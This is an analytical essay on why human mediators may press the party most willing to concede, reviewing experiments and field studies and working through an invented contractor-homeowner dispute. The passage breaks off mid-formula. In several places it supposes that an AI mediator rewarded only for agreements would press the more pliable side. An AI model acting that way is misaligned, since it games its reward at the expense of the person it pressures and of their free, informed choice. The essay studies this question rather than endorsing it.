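# Why mediators press the party that will move, and whether AI mediators would do the same

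## What mediators do, and the claim that they press whoever will move

Mediation is negotiation with the help of a third party, the mediator, who works with the people in a dispute to find terms they will all accept but, unlike a judge, cannot impose any. If the sides don't agree, the dispute stays unsettled or goes back to court. People use mediators for divorces, unpaid bills, evictions, strikes and accident claims, and governments have used them in wars. In the United States, modern mediation developed around labour disputes. According to *Essentials of Mediation* (Folberg, Golann and colleagues, 2010), it spread through the civil courts from the late 1970s, after prominent judges had come to believe that the justice system was in crisis. Some judges order litigants to try mediation before trial, but the parties can still refuse every offer.

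People who worry about a mediator's influence are usually told that the mediator decides nothing, because the parties are free to refuse. Honeyman (1985), in *Patterns of Bias in Mediation*, thought this true only to a degree. He mediated labour and environmental disputes, and he observed that more than one set of terms will often make an acceptable deal, which gives the mediator great influence over which set the parties adopt. He also repeated a joke among mediators, in which a mediator listens politely to both sides until he knows which is weaker, and then "jumps on that one with both feet". The serious claim behind the joke is that mediators who need agreements press whoever is easier to move, and give way to whoever shouts or threatens to leave. Whether human mediators do this is a separate question from whether an AI mediator would do it if it were rewarded for agreements.

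### How a session runs

Folberg and colleagues describe how the mediation of a civil case usually went as of 2010, though practice varies a good deal. The mediator first talks to the lawyers to find out who needs to attend and what is holding up a deal. Both sides then meet the mediator in one room, where the lawyers argue and the parties may speak, sometimes angrily. After that, most commercial mediators separate the sides and shuttle between them, meeting each side privately in what is called a caucus. In a dispute about money, the parties may spend most of their time in caucus and come together again only to sign. Family mediators usually keep everyone in the same room.

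Caucuses bear on pressure because in them each side learns about the other mainly through the mediator. In one of the textbook's cases, an accident victim with $6,000 in out-of-pocket losses demanded $1.2 million, and the insurer's adjuster refused to respond. In caucus, the mediator asked the victim's lawyer for a much lower figure and offered to tell the adjuster that the victim had come down only as a favor to her. She expected the insurer to respond in kind. Three hours later the case settled for $27,500. The textbook presents this as good technique, and it may well have been. Coben, a law professor who mediates, describes a less comfortable use of the same control over information. A mediator can exaggerate progress early on to keep a party going, then warn of stalemate when a deal is close to get the last concession.

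When bargaining stalls, the mediator may make what practitioners call a mediator's proposal, putting specific terms to both sides for a confidential yes or no. If both accept, they have a settlement. If either refuses, the mediator reports only that there is no deal. Global Resolutions' *The Benefits of a “Failed” Mediation* explains that a side that refused never learns that the other accepted. Saying yes therefore does not weaken a side's position in later bargaining.

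### A contractor and a homeowner

In an invented case, a contractor claims $30,000 from a homeowner, who offers $20,000. Privately, the contractor would take as little as $21,000 and the homeowner would pay as much as $27,000. These limits are their reservation points, the worst terms each would accept rather than have no agreement. Both would prefer any price within that $6,000 range to walking away, but every dollar the contractor gains within it is a dollar the homeowner loses. A deal at $22,000 and a deal at $26,000 count the same in the mediator's settlement rate, which is the share of mediated cases that end in agreement.

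Neither party knows the other's limit. The mediator starts out knowing neither limit, and may learn only what the parties hint at in caucus. Honeyman passes on the advice never to tell a mediator your bottom line if you hope to do better than it.

The contractor is calm and needs cash, while the homeowner is angry and threatens to leave. Here the contractor is the pliable party, meaning the side that gives more ground for the same amount of pressure. The homeowner is the assertive party, meaning the side that resists concessions, shows anger or threatens to walk out. These differences don't show who is right about the bill. Even if the contractor's work was excellent, the need for cash would still lower that $21,000 limit. *Mediator Fairness* (Kluwer Mediation Blog, 2018) raises a concern about a party in the same position, Paula, whose debts make her readier to take a small sum now.

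The weaker party is often the one more willing to concede, but not always. A large company may concede quickly because it fears publicity, while a tenant with nothing left to lose may refuse to move.

### Facilitative and evaluative mediators

Mediators disagree about how far they should intervene, and the two approaches are usually called facilitative and evaluative. Riskin (1996), in *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques*, proposed a grid for classifying mediators, partly to help people choose one, and practitioners still use both terms. A facilitative mediator asks the parties about the strengths and weaknesses of each case, draws out what they need and helps them exchange offers. An evaluative mediator assesses the case herself, predicts what a court would do, and may suggest terms and urge the parties to accept them. Alone with the contractor, a facilitative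 mediator might ask how long the business could wait for a trial, while an evaluative mediator might say that a court would probably award less than $30,000.

Facilitative mediators can press parties as well as evaluative ones, according to a post on the Kluwer Mediation Blog that criticises both labels. A "reality-testing" question, which invites a party to reconsider its chances, implies that the party is unrealistic, and a mediator can put more such questions to one side than to the other. Many mediators also mix the two styles within a single case. Garcia's *How Mediation Works* cites a list of the typical stages of facilitative mediation that includes "generating movement by forceful persuasion". The claim about pressure applies to mediators who aim at settlement, not to transformative mediators, who support the conversation and let the parties decide whether to solve anything.

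Pressing is behaviour meant to make a party lower its demands or accept terms, whatever the mediator's style. The research article *Friendly Persuasion in Civil Case Mediations* counts calling for concessions, expressing disappointment and noting a lack of progress as forms of it. Some practitioners are open about pressing parties. *A Meek Mediator Is A Weak Mediator* (2016), a local newspaper-style column from the Vail Valley Partnership, states that "Pressure must be applied". Others find it awkward. Fraser's *Pragmatic Tactics in Mediation*, a study of labour, divorce and community cases, found that mediators tried to convince a party that the present offer was the best it would get, without seeming determined to reach a deal at all costs.

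### The claim as an argument

Spelled out, the suspicion about mediators has five premises:

1. Courts, clients and employers reward mediators for agreements.
2. Pressing produces agreements.
3. Pressure yields most when the mediator puts it on the pliable party.
4. The rules of the profession do not prevent this.
5. The pliable party ends up worse off, or the agreement fails.

The first four together imply how mediators will behave, and the last describes the downside of that behaviour. The mediator need not be cynical, or even aware of the pattern. A mediator who talks to both sides and gets movement only from the contractor will tend to spend the afternoon with the contractor.

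Each premise is open to challenge. On rewards, the Vail Valley Partnership column points out that a mediator collects the same fee whatever happens, and treats this as a temptation to give up too early. But the column overlooks the influence of those who refer cases. Bush and Folger, in *Mediation and Social Justice*, observe that a mediator's clients often include a court or an agency as well as the two parties, and that these institutions mostly want cases disposed of quickly. Honeyman mentions the need to show progress to the appointing agency and to one's peers. The reward may therefore be future referrals, even if the contract offers no bonus for a deal.

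Practitioners are more confident that pressing works than the evidence warrants. An American Bar Association task force reviewed the empirical studies of mediation techniques and found that no particular technique had a consistent effect, according to the Kluwer Mediation Blog post on the two labels. If pressing does not produce agreements, a mediator who wants agreements has no good reason to press anyone, though she may believe she does.

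In Mondaq's *Settlement Anxiety*, a divorce lawyer describes a mediator who said he was creating "settlement anxiety" in the lawyer's client. The lawyer asks whether a mediator who knows that one side will never settle on reasonable terms should make the reasonable side anxious just to get a deal. The lawyer thinks not, but does not claim to have seen a mediator do this.

Bush and Folger quote standards that require family mediators to suspend or end a session when the parties are about to sign an unconscionable agreement. Such a rule would do little for the contractor, because nobody would call $22,000 unconscionable when the contractor's own limit is $21,000. Where guidance is missing or ambiguous, JAMS (2025), a company that provides mediators, favours interventions that move the parties towards a reasonable position "and thus toward settlement".

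Applying this argument to AI requires a further inference. Suppose a developer trains a mediating system with an agreement reward, a signal given only or mainly when the parties reach a deal. The premises about rewards and pliability seem to apply to it much as they do to a person. But the inference also assumes that the system can tell from a conversation which side will move, and that nothing else in its training stops it from pressing that side. Studies of human mediators cannot establish either assumption.

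### Four claims that need separate evidence

People who repeat the joke about the weaker side tend to make four claims at once: that mediators press the parties, that they press one party harder than the other, that they do so because that party is more willing to move, and that this causes harm. Proving one of these claims may tell us nothing about the next.

The claim that mediators press parties is the easiest to support. Bush and Folger cite studies of court-referred cases in which mediators applied both subtle and overt pressure to settle. But that finding would also fit a mediator who pressed the contractor and the homeowner equally hard. The parties might even welcome that. According to the Kluwer Mediation Blog post on styles, participants in large commercial cases with good lawyers on each side may think some pressure on everyone is necessary.

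Showing that a mediator presses one party harder requires comparing what the mediator does in both rooms. Complaints from one side are a poor substitute, partly because all kinds of parties make them. *Mediators need to examine the strengths and weaknesses of each case*, from the law firm CBP, objects to mediators who press defendants and their insurers to pay when the defendant would very likely win at a hearing. Insurers are not usually considered the weak party. Bush and Folger cite the labour mediator Howard Bellman, who said his job was to "make the lion-lamb relationship clear to the lamb". The insurers' complaint and Bellman's remark both suggest one-sided pressure, but on very different parties.

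Even a careful count of how often mediators press each party would not show why they do it. The contractor may have overcharged, and the mediator may spend longer with the contractor because $30,000 is further from what a court would award. Or the mediator may understand the homeowner better. Bush and Folger argue that mediators, who mostly come from majority groups, find it harder to follow parties who do not. Power is the rival explanation that is hardest to rule out. *New Toolkit Helps Mediators Manage Power Imbalances Within Eviction Cases* (Wang, 2026) describes a common scene in which an experienced lawyer faces a tenant who has no lawyer and is unsure what the terms mean. That tenant is poorly informed, outmatched and probably also willing to concede, so a record of mediators pressing such tenants would not show which of these led to the pressure.

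The informative cases are those where the more powerful party is also the more willing to move. *Take This Some Darn Good Reasons Mediations Succeed or Fail* (Kluwer Mediation Blog, 2012) describes one. A plaintiff in a discrimination case demanded a mediator's proposal, but the employer would not allow one. The plaintiff then emailed the mediator privately to ask whether he would have recommended the plaintiff's number. The mediator said yes, though he knew the plaintiff might use the answer against him. The employer was unhappy, and the case settled soon afterwards. An employer normally has more money and more lawyers than an employee, yet the mediator backed the more insistent side, and the writer remarks that in stalemates like this "the bully usually wins". This is only one anecdote, and the mediator may just have thought the plaintiff was right, since the writer considered the sum reasonable.

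People who argue about whether a settlement harmed someone often compare it with different things. If the contractor settles for $22,000, that is $1,000 better than the contractor's limit and $2,000 short of the middle of the range. The contractor has gained compared with having no deal, but has probably lost compared with what an even-handed mediator might have brought about. Another view is that the amount is the wrong thing to look at. A Kluwer Mediation Blog post on Paula's debts leans towards judging a settlement by whether the decision was fully informed and autonomous, and keeping the mediator's own idea of fairness out of it. Mediators call this principle self-determination, meaning that each party decides freely, and with adequate information, whether to settle and on what terms. On this view, any complaint the contractor has would be about how the mediator obtained the contractor's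 agreement.

Bush and Folger infer that a weaker party is likely to fare badly in a pressured settlement, though they acknowledge that no significant body of research documents whether mediated terms are fair. They cite a 1993 study of small claims in which members of racial minorities more often than not did worse in mediation than in court, but the study doesn't establish whether pressing affected those outcomes. Honeyman, also without data, believed nearly the reverse. He thought the weaker side gains disproportionately from mediation because a stronger party that has to explain itself to an outsider must argue from law or common sense, and gives ground in doing so. By the time the mediator starts pressing the weaker side, he thought, the stronger side has already made its concessions or indicated that it will.

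Some of the harm may not show until later. A contractor who feels cheated can sign at $22,000 and then refuse to finish the work. Only someone who follows the case after the signing would find out.

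## Pressing: when mediators resort to it and whether it produces agreements

A mediator who wants an agreement can press the parties, look for terms that suit both sides, offer one of them something extra, or wait. Carnevale (1986), in *Strategic Choice in Mediation*, proposed a model of which of these a mediator will choose, and psychologists have tested it mostly on students. Most of the research on whether pressing produces agreements comes from real disputes, where cause and effect are harder to separate.

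### The strategic choice model

The model's two variables are concern, meaning how much the mediator cares that the parties get what they want, and perceived common ground, meaning how likely the mediator thinks it is that some solution would satisfy both. Concern need not be a warm feeling, and the National Science Foundation, which funded experiments on the theory, described it as the mediator's incentives.

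A mediator who cares about the parties and thinks a mutually acceptable deal is likely will search for one, because searching takes only time and finding it gives the parties what they want. Carnevale calls this integration. For the contractor and the homeowner, such a deal might be a lower price paid at once, since the contractor needs cash.

If she cares but sees no such deal, searching for one looks pointless, and persuading the parties to expect less would defeat her purpose. She can still make agreement more attractive by adding something from outside the dispute, which Carnevale calls compensation. For example, a manager settling a quarrel between two regional offices might promise one of them some new accounts.

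A mediator who cares little how the parties fare but thinks they will probably agree has no reason to make an effort, so she leaves them to negotiate on their own. In the model, this strategy is called inaction.

The prediction is that a mediator will press when she cares little about the parties' aspirations and sees little common ground between them. Waiting will not produce a deal, and she doubts there is one to find. She could offer the parties something of her own to settle, but she does not value their welfare enough to give it up. Getting them to want less, or making walking away look worse, puts the burden on them instead. This reasoning assumes that she still wants an agreement, since otherwise she could leave. The prediction therefore fits a mediator whose reward depends on reaching a settlement, whatever its terms. Carnevale advised disputants to choose mediators who value their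 aspirations.

He also noted that mediators can choose only from the strategies available to them. Most mediators in civil cases have nothing to give away, which rules out compensation. A caring mediator who sees no common ground may then end up pressing too, because the only alternative is to let the talks fail.

The mediator responds to the common ground she perceives, and she can be wrong. The contractor and the homeowner have room for a deal, but she sees only two distant offers and an angry homeowner. Mediators judge common ground largely by how cooperative the parties seem, so by the model's logic the homeowner's anger could lead her to press. The model does not predict which party she would press, though. It has a single term for concern, the value she places on the parties' joint welfare, rather than one for each party.

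### Testing the model on students

Carnevale and Conlon (1988), in a paper on time pressure, and Carnevale and Henry (1989) ran similar experiments. Each participant played a mediator in a dispute over three issues, suggested settlements, and chose messages from a fixed list to send to two simulated negotiators. To suggest common ground, the experimenters made the negotiators' offers converge. To create concern, they told the mediator that both negotiators were highly regarded in their organisation, would evaluate the mediator's performance, and would meet the mediator afterwards. In the low-concern version, they described the negotiators as laggards and mentioned no evaluation or meeting.

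Conlon, Carnevale and Murnighan (1991), in *Intravention*, report that the results supported the model. But these experiments cannot distinguish a mediator who is kind from one who is accountable to the disputants, because a mediator who expects them to grade her has a selfish reason to please them.

Conlon and colleagues then ran a cleaner test on 222 business students, using lottery tickets instead of the story about evaluations. In the low-concern condition, a student with no other stake earned a fixed number of tickets for any agreement, which is close to judging a mediator by her settlement rate. In the high-concern condition, students earned more tickets for deals that were better for both disputants. The disputants were two computer programs, presented as managers, that made either large or small concessions over eight rounds. The table covers the students who could not impose an outcome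 and had no interest opposed to the disputants'. The paper calls integration "problem solving".

| Concern | Common ground | Predicted strategy | Its share of messages | Most used strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Much | Integration | 46% | Integration |
| High | Little | Compensation | 4% | Integration (39%) |
| Low | Much | Inaction | 51% | Inaction |
| Low | Little | Pressing | 30% | Integration (32%) |

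The results supported the predictions about integration and inaction but gave at most weak support to the one about pressing. Students who were paid for any agreement and faced stubborn managers pressed in 30% of their messages. They used each of the other strategies in an average of 23%, and the difference was not statistically significant. They did press more than students in the other three conditions, who pressed in 16% to 21% of messages. With 13 or 14 students in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

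Across the whole experiment, perceived common ground had the effect the model predicts, with students sending more pressing messages when the managers conceded little. The support is weaker for concern, the variable that matters for the suspicion about mediators. High concern led to more problem solving and less inaction, but the paper reports no matching effect on pressing.

Conlon and colleagues let the students write their own messages as well as choose from the list, whereas the earlier experiments had allowed only the list. From the list, students chose about twice as many problem-solving messages as pressing ones, 370 to 181. When they wrote their own, they produced more pressing messages than problem-solving ones, 100 to 71, with lines such as "Dropping down one letter won't do it!" (the letters stood for positions on an issue). The earlier experiments may therefore have understated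 how readily people press.

Some students also had the power to impose a settlement, and the experimenters introduced them as the managers' boss. They used that power in 72 of 110 cases, more often when the managers were uncooperative. They also pressed more before using it. Pressing and threats to impose made up about 36% of their messages, against 22% for students without the power (averaging the paper's figures across conditions). The two groups of students differed in both rank and the power to impose, so either could explain the difference in pressing.

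An experiment with real disputants supports this. McGillicuddy, Welton and Pruitt (1987), in *Third-Party Intervention*, randomly assigned cases at a community mediation centre to different procedures, in one of which the mediator would go on to act as arbitrator and so had more to threaten with than an ordinary mediator. According to Conlon and colleagues, mediators with that power were more forceful, and their disputants were less hostile and did more problem solving.

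None of this shows which party a mediator would press. In the 1991 experiment, the two programmed managers conceded at the same pace, so neither was easier to move.

Mediators and parties may also read pressing differently. In *Mediator behavior and interest*, Conlon (1989) had some students send messages typical of one of the four strategies and others receive them. The receivers' judgments of the mediator's concern and the chance of agreement fit the model better than the senders' did. Conlon's explanation is that people attribute others' behaviour to character and their own to the situation. A contractor under pressure may well conclude that the mediator does not care, while the mediator thinks she had no choice in the case.

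### Agreement rates in civil cases

*The effects of neutral, evaluative, and pressing mediator strategies* (Wall, Dunne and Chan-Serafin, 2011) is the most direct comparison of the strategies, covering 100 mediations of civil cases. Neutral mediators, who carried offers back and forth without judging them, reached agreement in 28% of their cases, compared with 57% for pressing mediators and 69% for evaluative ones.

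If the strategies caused those differences, pressing would be far better than passing messages, but a mediator who wanted only agreements should evaluate instead. The two strategies overlap, though, because an evaluative mediator who predicts a disappointing award in court is also trying to lower the contractor's demand. The figures support intervening more strongly than they support any particular way of doing it.

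However, the mediators chose their own strategies. One who senses that the parties are close to agreement may start to push, and one who thinks the case is hopeless may just carry offers between them. The study also found that mediators who kept to one strategy got more agreements, but this too may reflect how the case was going, since mediators may switch because the first strategy is failing.

All of these mediators were trying to get an agreement, and none used transformative techniques. Part of Wall and colleagues' explanation, quoted in a practitioner's blog post, *Revisiting Mediation Styles and Their Correlation to Results* (2012), was that "the mediators were judged according to their agreement rates". The sample is therefore relevant to the suspicion about mediators, but it included no mediators without that incentive for comparison.

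Pressing and evaluating only modestly reduced the parties' satisfaction, which surprised the researchers. *Friendly Persuasion in Civil Case Mediations* followed up with transcripts of fifty cases in which a mediator had used an assertive strategy and the parties had settled. The mediators first established their legitimacy. They then alternated between assertive and neutral behaviour from one round to the next, ratcheted the parties forward in small steps, and worked to lower what each hoped to get. Because all fifty cases settled, we can learn from the transcripts how mediators make pressing tolerable, but not whether it produced the settlements. The alternation is also hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that consistent mediators did better.

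### The 2017 review

*Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017) reviewed 47 studies for an American Bar Association task force whose members included Wall and Honeyman. Nineteen of the studies examined whether pressing or directive behaviour was associated with settlement or related outcomes. Eleven reported at least one result in which pressing went with more settlement or a similar benefit, fourteen at least one showing no effect, and five at least one showing a negative effect. These counts overlap because many studies reported several results.

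The five negative studies are weaker evidence against pressing than they seem. Two use overlapping data from Wall's civil cases and count as negative because pressing mediators settled fewer cases than evaluative ones, though they settled more than neutral ones. A third, on child custody in Maryland, found no link between directive mediators and settlement, only more adversarial court motions afterwards. Wissler also gave every study equal weight regardless of rigor, so the counts can't be read as odds.

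Even the same tactic in the same kind of dispute gave conflicting results. Two studies of labour mediation tested whether agreements were more common when the mediator stressed the cost of continued disagreement. Karim and Pegnetter (1983) found that they were less common for union negotiators and more common for management negotiators. Dilts and Karim (1990) found that they were more common for union negotiators, but found no relationship for management negotiators.

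Researchers also disagree about what some studies found. *Friendly Persuasion in Civil Case Mediations* cites Carnevale and Pegnetter (1985) as showing that pressing works in labour mediation, but Wissler lists the same study among those that found no relationship between directive tactics and settlement.

Asking the parties for their own suggestions has a better record than pressing. It generally increased settlement, and no study in the review found that it did harm, though fewer studies had examined it. In virtually every study that measured the parties' opinion of the mediator, the process and the outcome, pressure and criticism either made no difference to it or made it worse. This evidence gives a mediator who cares only about her settlement rate no clear reason to prefer pressing, and some reason to ask more questions.

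### Hard cases and stubborn parties

Carnevale's model may explain why the results are mixed. If mediators press when they see little common ground, they will press most often in the cases least likely to settle. A study that simply compares cases with and without pressing will then make pressing look less effective than it is.

Zubek and colleagues (1992) faced this problem in community mediation. When mediators applied more pressure, fewer cases settled and parties achieved less of what they wanted, even after the researchers accounted for each case's initial difficulty. The researchers thought that stubborn parties had both provoked the pressure and prevented the settlements, and did not conclude that pressure had backfired.

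The selection of cases can also make pressing look more effective than it is. Wall and Rude (1991) found that a judge's more assertive techniques were associated with more settlements, but the judge held settlement conferences only in cases where he expected them to be productive.

*The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), a meta-analysis, found that negotiators under high time pressure conceded more and were more likely to agree. A mediator who presses hardest in the last hour may therefore get credit for concessions that the deadline would have produced anyway.

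Several researchers have therefore asked when pressing helps. Lim and Carnevale (1990) found that it was associated with more settlement in very hostile disputes and less in calmer ones, but they relied on mediators' accounts of their own cases. In *Mediator Tactics and Sources of Conflict*, Posthuma, Dworkin and Swift (2002) instead surveyed the parties, who were union and management negotiators for public employees such as teachers, police officers and firefighters. Of these negotiators, 149 answered two questionnaires about two months apart.

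Overall, pressure had almost no relationship with settlement in their data. Where inflexibility had been an obstacle, pressure was associated with better outcomes, but the result was only marginally significant (p < 0.10) and accounted for about 2% of the variation between cases. The negotiators rated settlement themselves, and the rating included whether the agreement felt like theirs. They rated the obstacles in the same questionnaire, and people whose talks have gone badly may remember the other side as more rigid than it was.

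When parties were inflexible, a tactic that Posthuma and colleagues called "discussing alternatives" was associated with worse outcomes, and the association was statistically significant. Their measure of this tactic included pointing out the costs of disagreement, which many would regard as pressing. So even within this study, the conclusion that pressure helps with inflexible parties depends on which behaviour is called pressure.

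An experiment avoids the problem that mediators may press because a case is already hard. In *Cultural contingencies of mediation*, Salmon, Gelfand and colleagues (2013) paired 55 American students with 55 Turkish students to negotiate a quarrel between neighbours over issues such as noise, garbage and parking. They randomly assigned each pair to no mediator, a computer mediator that only suggested terms, or one that also threatened penalties. The students believed the mediator was a person, except for two pairs, whom the researchers excluded. The threatening mediator played a building manager who could put a tenant on probation or recommend eviction, with penalties of 60 to 120 points.

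Only five pairs failed to reach a deal, so the researchers measured the quality of the deals. They used a score out of 1,000, which was higher when fewer alternative deals would have made one student better off without hurting the other. Threats raised the scores of difficult pairs but lowered those of willing ones. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of openness to mediation, a pair's score fell about 144 points more with the threatening mediator than on average across the three conditions. The pattern was similar for trust in the other student. The results for willingness to concede and for motivation to deal with other cultures were in the same direction but just short of statistical significance.

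Pressing may therefore do more good with people who resist a deal than with people who would have found a decent one themselves. But the mediator threatened only eight pairs and imposed a penalty in one, so many of the pairs were reacting to its introduction, which told them what it could do. It also had more power than most human mediators have. The researchers averaged the two students' attitudes, so a pair with one stubborn student and one willing one counted the same as a pair of moderates. The mediator's programmers had built it to press the uncooperative side, by threatening whichever student stopped making offers, made bad ones or rejected good ones.

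## Pliability: why pressure would fall on the side that moves

The suspicion is that human mediators press the side that is already giving way, the opposite of what Salmon and colleagues' program does. Carnevale's model does not cover which side mediators press, so this part of the suspicion needs its own argument.

Pliability is how much ground a party gives for a given amount of pressure. It is different from how much the party has left to give. The contractor can come down $9,000 before reaching the $21,000 limit, and the homeowner can go up $7,000 before reaching $27,000. The homeowner has nearly as much room, but a mediator has to push harder to get any of it.

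### Pliable, weak, wrong or reasonable

A weak party has few resources or a poor alternative to settling, but it may not be pliable. The homeowner could be a surgeon who can afford ten trials but hates conflict so much that one stern conversation gets her to pay the whole bill. Or he could be a retired bus driver whom a lawsuit would ruin, but who is so sure the contractor cheated him that he won't pay more than $20,000. A mediator looking for an easy concession would press the surgeon and leave the bus driver alone.

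Advocate Magazine's *How third-party funders change the chemistry of settlements* (2017) describes a poor party who became hard to move. The widow of a construction worker killed by a falling wall sued the maker of a defective part, among others. She was backed by a litigation funder, which pays for a lawsuit in return for a share of the proceeds. The defendants brought more lawyers than she did. She let her lawyer tell the mediator that the funder would pay for as long a pre-trial fight as the defendants wanted, and the mediator used this to get a much higher offer from them. The merits of her claim had not changed, but the disclosure showed that the defendants could not wear her down, and the mediator pressed them instead.

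A party can also be wrong and refuse to move. In another case in the same article, an engineer said her employer had fired her for reporting unsafe products. Her only witness besides herself was an expert the judge was likely to exclude. The employer raised its offer from $5 million to $15 million, but she would not negotiate unless it started at $30 million. The case went to trial and she lost.

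Reasonable parties are harder to tell apart from pliable ones, because both move. A reasonable party moves when it hears a good reason, while a pliable one moves under pressure whether or not there is a reason. If the mediator shows the contractor a photograph of cracked tiles and the contractor lowers the price by $3,000, she may wrongly conclude that the contractor is easy to push. She may also mistake a contractor who opened at a fair $24,000 for a stubborn one, because that contractor has little to give up.

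Overclaiming is the biggest problem for anyone studying this. Suppose the work was worth $24,000 and the contractor asked for $30,000 to leave room for bargaining. The contractor can concede $6,000 and still get everything the homeowner owes. A mediator who presses for that $6,000 is correcting an inflated claim, but in a record of who conceded, this looks the same as exploiting someone who gives in easily.

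### Closing a $10,000 gap

The numbers in this example are invented. The mediator needs $10,000 in concessions to close the gap between $30,000 and $20,000. Let x be the contractor's concession and y the homeowner's, both in thousands of dollars, so that x + y = 10. Suppose getting x from the contractor takes x² units of effort, and getting y from the homeowner takes 4y², because the homeowner argues back and threatens to leave.

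Because effort rises with the square of the concession, each further $1,000 is harder to get than the last. The contractor's first $1,000 takes one unit of effort, the second takes three and the third takes five. The homeowner's first takes four units and the second takes twelve. A mediator who always seeks the next $1,000 from whichever side requires less effort ends up with $8,000 from the contractor and $2,000 from the homeowner, using 80 units in total. An even split would have taken 125.

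| What the mediator minimises | Contractor gives | Homeowner gives | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + 4y² | $8,000 | $2,000 | $22,000 |
| x + 4y | $9,000 | $1,000 | $21,000 |
| x² + 4y² + (x − y)² | $6,667 | $3,333 | $23,333 |

In the second row, each $1,000 takes the same effort as the one before it, so the mediator has no reason to turn to the homeowner until the contractor refuses to go below $21,000. This would happen even if the homeowner were only slightly harder to move than the contractor, rather than four times as hard.

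The third row adds a penalty for unequal concessions, as if the mediator also cared about fairness. The contractor does better but still gives up twice as much as the homeowner. A heavier penalty would bring the price closer to $25,000 without reaching it. Equal concessions are also a crude standard of fairness, since they take the opening positions at face value. If the contractor had opened at $34,000, equal concessions would have led to a price of $27,000.

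The same arithmetic would apply to a machine if its training rewarded deals and penalized effort. But the arithmetic holds only if the mediator knows which side is easier to move and pressure does not backfire. Melissa Gomez, a jury consultant who has seen it backfire, writes in a response printed with Wall and Chan-Serafin (2009), in *Civil Case Mediations*, that a party facing aggressive techniques may decide that the mediator is biased and stop listening. This risk makes the squared version more realistic than the linear one, and it gives even a lazy mediator a reason to stop before the contractor's limit.

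### What the firmer side would win without a mediator

The contractor might have settled at $22,000 in direct talks with the homeowner. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer gains by being visibly unable to concede. If the homeowner can convince the contractor that $21,500 is the maximum, the contractor has to choose between $21,500 and nothing, and will take the money.

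Defendants in civil cases often arrive with a commitment of this kind. Paul Scoptur, a trial lawyer who also responded to Wall and Chan-Serafin, explains that the defence can offer only what an insurance adjuster or claims committee has authorised, give or take 10 or 20 percent. The engineer had one too, because her funder took a larger percentage of any recovery below $30 million, which made every offer under that figure feel like a loss. She held to that commitment and lost the settlement as a result.

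Ariel Rubinstein reached a similar conclusion about patience in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). In his model, two people take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and both lose something by waiting. When offers follow each other quickly, each person's share depends on how impatient the other is. If the contractor loses twice as much from delay as the homeowner does, the contractor gets a third of the $6,000 between their limits, and the price is $23,000.

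A mediator who only minimises effort leaves the contractor $1,000 worse off than that baseline, while one who also dislikes unequal concessions leaves the contractor about $333 better off. These figures depend on invented numbers, and Rubinstein assumed that each side knows the other's limit, which is not true here. But the comparison shows why a lopsided settlement is poor evidence against a mediator. The firmer side would probably have done better anyway, and the mediator is responsible only for the difference between the settlement and what the two sides would have agreed without her.

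The mediator could widen that difference through what she learns in private. In direct talks, the contractor would try to hide the need for cash. *The case for private caucus* (Jerome, 2017) recommends caucuses partly because parties find it easier there to show they are willing to be flexible. If the contractor tells her about the need for cash, she knows where to push, whereas the homeowner alone would have had to guess.

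Honeyman denied that pressing the weaker side late in a mediation is evidence of bias. He argued that the mediator is only recognising an existing difference in power, and that if mediators ignored such differences, stronger parties would get little from mediation and soon avoid it. This is a fair defence of a mediator who leaves the contractor at $23,000, but not of one who uses what the contractor told her in caucus to get to $22,000.

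### Pressing the side that blocks the deal

A mediator could reason the other way. The contractor is already conceding and the homeowner is the obstacle, so she should press the homeowner.

Researchers have used control theory to explain such choices. It treats a mediator somewhat like a thermostat. She compares the present state of the talks with her goal and acts to reduce the difference. *Mediator Pressing Techniques* (2012) builds a theoretical model of pressing on this idea, with eight factors that affect how much a mediator presses:

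- the disputants' aspirations
- the disputants' flexibility
- inadequate progress
- the stage of the mediation
- earlier pressing
- the mediator's power
- culture
- the type of dispute

The thermostat idea by itself leaves open whether a flexible party should get more pressure or less. A flexible party needs less because it moves without any, but it also yields more when pressed. A mediator will press the homeowner if she responds to whatever is keeping the gap open, and the contractor if she responds to whatever closes it fastest.

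Wall and Chan-Serafin tested some of these ideas on 62 civil cases. An observer stayed with each mediator throughout and recorded what everyone said. The 29 mediators, who were lawyers and judges, had handled an average of about 600 cases each. They pressed either side when it expressed high goals, but pressed plaintiffs harder than defendants. Plaintiffs also made larger concessions. The researchers explain this as a self-reinforcing cycle in which mediators see plaintiffs concede more over the years, come to expect it, and press them harder, which leads plaintiffs to concede more.

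This is the closest these studies come to direct evidence that pressure goes to the side that moves. But the mediators seem to have been responding to what plaintiffs usually do, so a stubborn plaintiff would get the extra pressure too. Overclaiming by plaintiffs could also explain much of the extra pressure. Jeri Kagel, a trial consultant who responded to the article, points out that a defendant who has offered nothing starts at zero, while a plaintiff can start as high as she likes, which leaves her more room to come down. Kagel also complains that the article never defines an aggressive tactic or a low concession.

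The researchers expected mediators to press more when the parties conceded little and were failing to agree, but this prediction failed. The mediators pressed hard when they thought plaintiffs' opening demands were excessive, and few of those cases settled. In employment and contract cases, they got bogged down or impatient and told the parties just to exchange numbers. They pressed little in those cases, and few of them settled either. So the mediators did not consistently press whoever was blocking a deal.

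The researchers also detected no effect of the mediators' behaviour on whether cases settled. It made no difference in 27 of the 62 cases, because the talks stalled at once or the parties quickly reached a deal on their own. If this finding is right, a mediator gains no settlements by pressing the party that is easier to move. The pressure could still have changed the price, because the researchers tested whether it affected the chance of agreement, not the terms.

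Honeyman thought mediators had reasons both to challenge and to protect a blocking party who was bargaining in bad faith. Close questioning can be quite effective against such a person. But if that person can stop a settlement, the mediator may end up covering for them, because exposing them could end the talks.

### Who gave ground in employment cases

*Inside the Caucus* (Klerman and Klerman, 2015) analyses notes from more than 400 employment disputes, such as claims of discrimination or wrongful dismissal. Lisa Klerman mediated the disputes and wrote the paper with Daniel Klerman, a law professor. Her notes record every offer, which makes them unusually good evidence of who conceded. Over 94% of the cases settled, on average much closer to the defendant's first offer than to the plaintiff's first demand. This held regardless of the type of case and the size of the law firm.

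Plaintiffs therefore gave up more dollars than defendants. This could be because plaintiffs were more pliable and the mediator took advantage of it, or simply because they asked for more at the start. The Klermans warn that the results may not apply to other mediators and that having the mediator as an author could introduce bias.

Schwab and Heise (2011), in *Splitting Logs*, show how much depends on the way we count. They studied 396 employment discrimination cases that settled in conferences run by magistrate judges in Chicago's federal court. Their measure of the plaintiff's bargaining power is

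b = (S − O) / (D − O),

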